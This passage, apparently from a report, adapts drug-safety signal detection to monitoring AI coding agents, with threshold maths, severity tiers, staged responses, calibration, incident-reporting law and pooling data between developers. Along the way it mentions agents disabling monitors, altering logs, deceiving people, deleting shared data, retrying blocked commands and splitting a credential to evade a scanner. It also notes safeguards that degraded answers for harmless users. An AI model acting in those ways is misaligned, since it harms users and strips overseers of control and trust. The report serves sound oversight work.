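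In these figures, the loss from acting is a one-time amount. Suppose the developer can instead pause the version at a loss of 0.02 units a day and restore it with no further loss. Pausing during the investigation is then worthwhile when p is above 2%, however short the investigation is, because each day of the pause prevents p × 1 units of expected harm.

Irreversible harm justifies action at a lower probability than reversible harm. If backups can restore nine in ten of the deleted branches at almost no cost, the preventable harm falls from 50 times the cost of acting to 5 times, and the probability threshold rises from 2% to 20%. If nothing can restore them, the threshold stays at 2%. The same number of deletions can therefore justify a withdrawal in one product and only an investigation in another.

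When the harm is uncertain, the rule should use the average harm, which can be much larger than the most likely harm. Suppose the harm has a 90% chance of being 10 times the loss caused by acting and a 10% chance of being 410 times that loss. Using the most likely harm would give a threshold of 10%, but the average harm is 50 times the loss, so the correct threshold is again 2%. But this result depends on a guess about the worst case. If the chance of the large harm were 5%, the average would be 30 times the loss and the threshold 3.3%. When the answer depends this much on severity, investigators should try to find out how bad the behavior can get as well as whether it is real.

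### Events for which one case is enough

Drug regulators give reports of some events special attention regardless of statistical criteria. EMA's *Signal management* describes a list of these designated medical events, which are inherently serious and often caused by medicines. One example is toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction.

The list helps identify side effects that the statistics miss. Among pairs that the three-report rule had not flagged, Candore found that 14.4% of those on the list were known side effects, compared with 2.3% of those involving serious events with a reported death. Patients often die of the illness that the drug was meant to treat, so a death is weak evidence against the drug. The designated events work better because they are serious and have few other explanations.

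A list for agents should meet both conditions. Deleting data can be very serious, but users ask for it all the time, so it resembles a reported death. Hardly any user asks an agent to switch off its own monitor. One possible arrangement, which a developer would have to test on its own records, is this:

| Tier | Examples | What starts an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disabling a monitor or altering logs, breaking into an outside company's system, deceiving a person with an invented identity | One confirmed case, on the same day |
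| 2 | Deleting shared data without a clear request, using credentials that nobody gave the agent | Three confirmed cases from different organizations in a month, or a statistical alarm |
| 3 | Retrying a blocked command in other words, changing files outside the task | A statistical alarm |

The cases have to be confirmed because most blocks are false alarms. The first tier should also exclude security tests that the target's owner has authorized. The cost-based rule supports this low threshold. If the possible harm is 1,000 times the cost of acting, and investigating costs 5% as much as acting, an investigation is worthwhile even when the chance of recurrence is only 0.005%.

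A tier determines how soon somebody investigates a signal. It shouldn't automatically lead to a withdrawal, because one break-in could come from a single misconfigured test. The list also needs regular revision, because it will be missing anything nobody thought of in advance. EMA reviews its own list in light of experience.

### Responses short of withdrawal

According to the European Medicines Agency, its safety committee can recommend no action, further monitoring, a study by the manufacturer, a change to the product information or urgent restrictions in response to a signal. Abraham and colleagues propose something similar for AI incidents. They match each phase of a problem to its own measures, which range from early-warning monitoring to mandatory reporting and audits.

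A developer of agents could move through four steps:

1. Closer sampling. The developer reviews all sessions of the suspect kind instead of, say, 10%. This prevents little harm by itself but collects evidence ten times as fast.
2. A new block rule. The monitor stops the specific action, such as deleting a branch on a shared server without an explicit request.
3. A limited rollback. Sessions with access to shared servers return to the previous version, and everyone else keeps the new one.
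4. Withdrawal of the version for all users.

Each step should be worth its extra cost over the previous one. The table uses invented costs and the same total harm of 50 units.

| Response | Cost | Harm prevented if the behavior is real | Threshold compared with doing nothing | Threshold compared with the milder response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New block rule | 0.1 | 30 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Limited rollback | 0.4 | 45 | 0.9% | 2% |
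| Withdrawal | 1 | 50 | 2% | 12% |

Withdrawing the version is better than doing nothing at probabilities above 2%. If a limited rollback is also possible, withdrawal adds 0.6 units of loss compared with the rollback and prevents only 5 more units of harm, so the developer should withdraw the version only above 12%. Without the milder options, the developer would have to choose between withdrawing too often and leaving users exposed.

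The first two steps also raise the counts even if the behavior has not become more common, so the developer should keep the old sampling and rules running alongside the new ones for a while to tell whether the response worked.

### Thresholds that are too low or too high

EMA's guideline warns that low thresholds can produce an unmanageable number of signals, more of them false, and leave fewer resources for the true ones. Candore reports that when the agency changed its screening methods, the number of highlighted pairs fell by 44%, from 134,396 to 74,707, while the number of validated signals rose from 3 to 7. Chance could explain that rise, and the new methods changed more than thresholds. Still, the agency evidently didn't have to give up the useful signals to highlight far fewer pairs. Even after the change, it validated only one signal for roughly every 10,700 highlighted pairs.

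Sidhu and colleagues expect that balancing sensitivity against alert fatigue will become harder as AI systems and their monitors grow. They give no measurements, but Anthropic's testers made fewer rejections late in a session, which suggests that the problem is real.

A low threshold for action also has downsides for users. Until Anthropic relaxed Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards in August, many people with harmless questions received a weaker model's answers. Users may also respond by turning off protections. Many Claude Code users already choose the mode that skips permission checks, possibly because of frequent interruptions, though they may have other reasons, such as working in an isolated environment. If a strict new rule drives 5% of users to that mode, the harm in their sessions should count against the rule.

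High thresholds cause harm by delaying action. The Sprint Fidelis was a wire that connected an implanted defibrillator to a patient's heart, and some of these wires broke and caused unnecessary shocks. According to the FDA, a later analysis found that data mining could have detected the problem in March 2006. Traditional methods detected it ten months later, in January 2007, and the manufacturer announced a withdrawal that October. Earlier action might have spared some patients these shocks, but the analysts had hindsight, and the same method might have raised many false alarms about other devices in March 2006.

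Similar cases have occurred with agents. A filter tuned to more catastrophic risks kept researchers from seeing two mass deletions by Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic found the false police tip only after 72 days. In both cases the records existed but nobody looked at them in time, though neither case involved a statistical threshold.

How a developer raises a threshold matters too. Candore found that requiring more reports removed many false positives with little loss of sensitivity, while requiring a higher ratio lost many real side effects and removed few false positives. The likely reason, from EMA's guideline, is that the ratio tends to reflect the size of the risk, so a high cut-off excludes real but moderate risks. For agents, a 1.5-fold increase in a common dangerous behavior can do more harm than a tenfold increase in a very rare one.

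### Calibrating the thresholds

A developer needs past cases with known answers to choose between thresholds. Drug researchers have built such collections, and *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances* uses one with 165 true and 234 false drug-event pairs, covering 181 drugs and four serious conditions. The false pairs are essential because a method that flags everything would score perfectly on the true ones.

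A developer could calibrate its thresholds in four steps:

1. List past incidents, with the date on which each behavior began and the date on which people noticed it. Add behaviors that investigators looked into and cleared.
2. Replay the old logs one day at a time, giving the method only the records available on that day. For each threshold, note which incidents it catches, how many days it saves and how many false alarms it raises.
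3. Plant increases. Take the counts from an ordinary month, add extra events to one behavior at a known rate, and measure how long each threshold takes to react. This covers sizes and speeds of increase that no past incident had.
4. Attach costs to the missed days and the false alarms, and pick the threshold with the lowest total.

The first step will probably yield few incidents. If a threshold catches 18 of 20, the 95% Wilson interval for its true hit rate runs from about 70% to 97%. The developer can plant as many increases as it likes, but these test only the statistics, not whether the monitor recognizes the behavior. If it never does, real incidents won't raise the count.

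The record of past incidents includes only those that somebody noticed, and *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* cautions that methods that detect established side effects well may not do as well on emerging ones. EMA's guideline treats performance figures as a way to compare methods within one database, not as fixed properties of a method.

The developer can also calibrate the probability p by having investigators record their estimate before each investigation and compare it with the result. If signals they rated at 10% turn out to be real 30% of the time, they are too skeptical and should scale their estimates up accordingly. Calibration takes dozens of investigations, so a new program would have to start with wide margins.

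### Who sets them, and when

EMA's guideline recommends that organizations specify and validate their decision process in advance, as far as possible, and document each decision. For the flu vaccine Fluzone in the 2010–11 season, FDA fixed the signaling threshold, data restrictions and adjustments beforehand to make the analysis more specific. The screening then detected an excess of febrile seizures in young children, the first vaccine signal FDA had found with its empirical Bayes program alone.

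A threshold chosen after the count is known is easy to adjust to get the desired decision. Suppose a new version is about to go to all users and the evidence gives an 8% chance of a dangerous behavior. Someone whose bonus depends on the release date could easily find a reason to set the threshold at 10%. People who would lose out from a delay should therefore not set the threshold.

An independent safety team may set the threshold for action too low, because it doesn't bear the losses from withdrawing an agent. One solution is for the product team to estimate those losses, the safety team to estimate the harm the agent could cause, and a third group to check both estimates and calculate the threshold before the release. Anyone who overrides the threshold afterwards would have to give their name and a written reason.

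Abraham and colleagues favor expert judgment over automatic triggers based on counts. A fixed threshold can still leave the decision to experts if crossing it starts a review with a deadline. The experts can still conclude that the signal is an artifact of a new monitor, but they have to examine it. Closer sampling takes few resources and is easy to undo, so it could start automatically.

### What the law requires developers to report

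Incident-reporting laws mostly concern harm that has already happened. Sidhu and colleagues compare the main ones.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report infrastructure disruptions within 2 days, deaths within 10 days and other serious incidents within 15 days. This requirement applies once the rules for that class of system take effect, and most coding agents fall outside the class. A separate duty, in effect since August 2025, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

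California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

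California gives the developer 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The final version of New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition but sets a deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days. It was due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

A statistical signal without a confirmed incident does not appear to trigger any of these duties. A doubling in blocked deletions involves no harm, so it falls outside the EU definition. California's deception clause comes closest to covering such a signal because it requires no injury, but it still requires an actual event. The OpenAI model that split a credential to get past a scanner might meet the first part of the clause, but one such act would probably not show the materially higher catastrophic risk that the clause also requires.

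Signals still matter legally, because investigating one may uncover an incident that the developer then has to report. This gives developers an incentive not to investigate. Sidhu and colleagues describe proposals to make near misses reportable as well. That would weaken the incentive and warn authorities earlier, but it would also give them more reports than they could handle if each one needs manual review. A quarterly table of counts and exposure for a few severe categories might be more useful to them than thousands of separate reports.

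### Pooling signals between developers

A behavior may be too rare for any one developer to detect but clear when several combine their counts. Suppose five developers each expect 2 events of some kind in a month and each observe 4. The MaxSPRT statistic for each is 4 × ln 2 − 2, or about 0.8, which is too low to cause concern. Together they have 20 events against 10 expected, and the statistic is 3.9, which exceeds the threshold of 3.18 for monitoring that continues until the expected count reaches 20.

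Pooling counts across developers helps most when the same cause affects several products, such as a malicious software package that misleads every agent that installs it. If only one developer's agent has the problem, adding the other developers' counts will dilute the signal, although their agents can serve as a comparison group.

Developers already learn from one another informally. OpenAI's disclosure of an embarrassing event in July 2026 led Anthropic to search its own test records and find incidents it had missed. But that depended on OpenAI's decision to publish. Because no single company sees every sign of harm, Sidhu and colleagues propose common monitoring guidelines and a reporting template. How companies should divide responsibility for monitoring remains an open question.

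Counts from different monitors aren't comparable, because monitors such as Cursor's and Codex's apply different policies to different parts of an agent's work. The participants would need common case definitions, and each would have to run the same planted cases through its monitor so that analysts could adjust for different catch rates. They would also have to agree on whether the same failure in many deployments counts as one incident or many, which Sidhu and colleagues note nobody has settled.

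Sharing data also puts people's privacy at risk, because attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information even after names are removed. Developers could avoid most of this risk by sharing only monthly counts, exposure and model versions, but investigators who wanted to read the cases would then have to ask each developer separately.

Developers also have commercial reasons not to share their data. The company with the best monitoring will report the most events and may look the most dangerous, and exposure figures reveal how much business each company has. An independent body could collect the tables in confidence and publish only the combined signals, much as the World Health Organization's program pools reports from national regulators. It would need a way to check the figures, because a company that counted events poorly could look safe.
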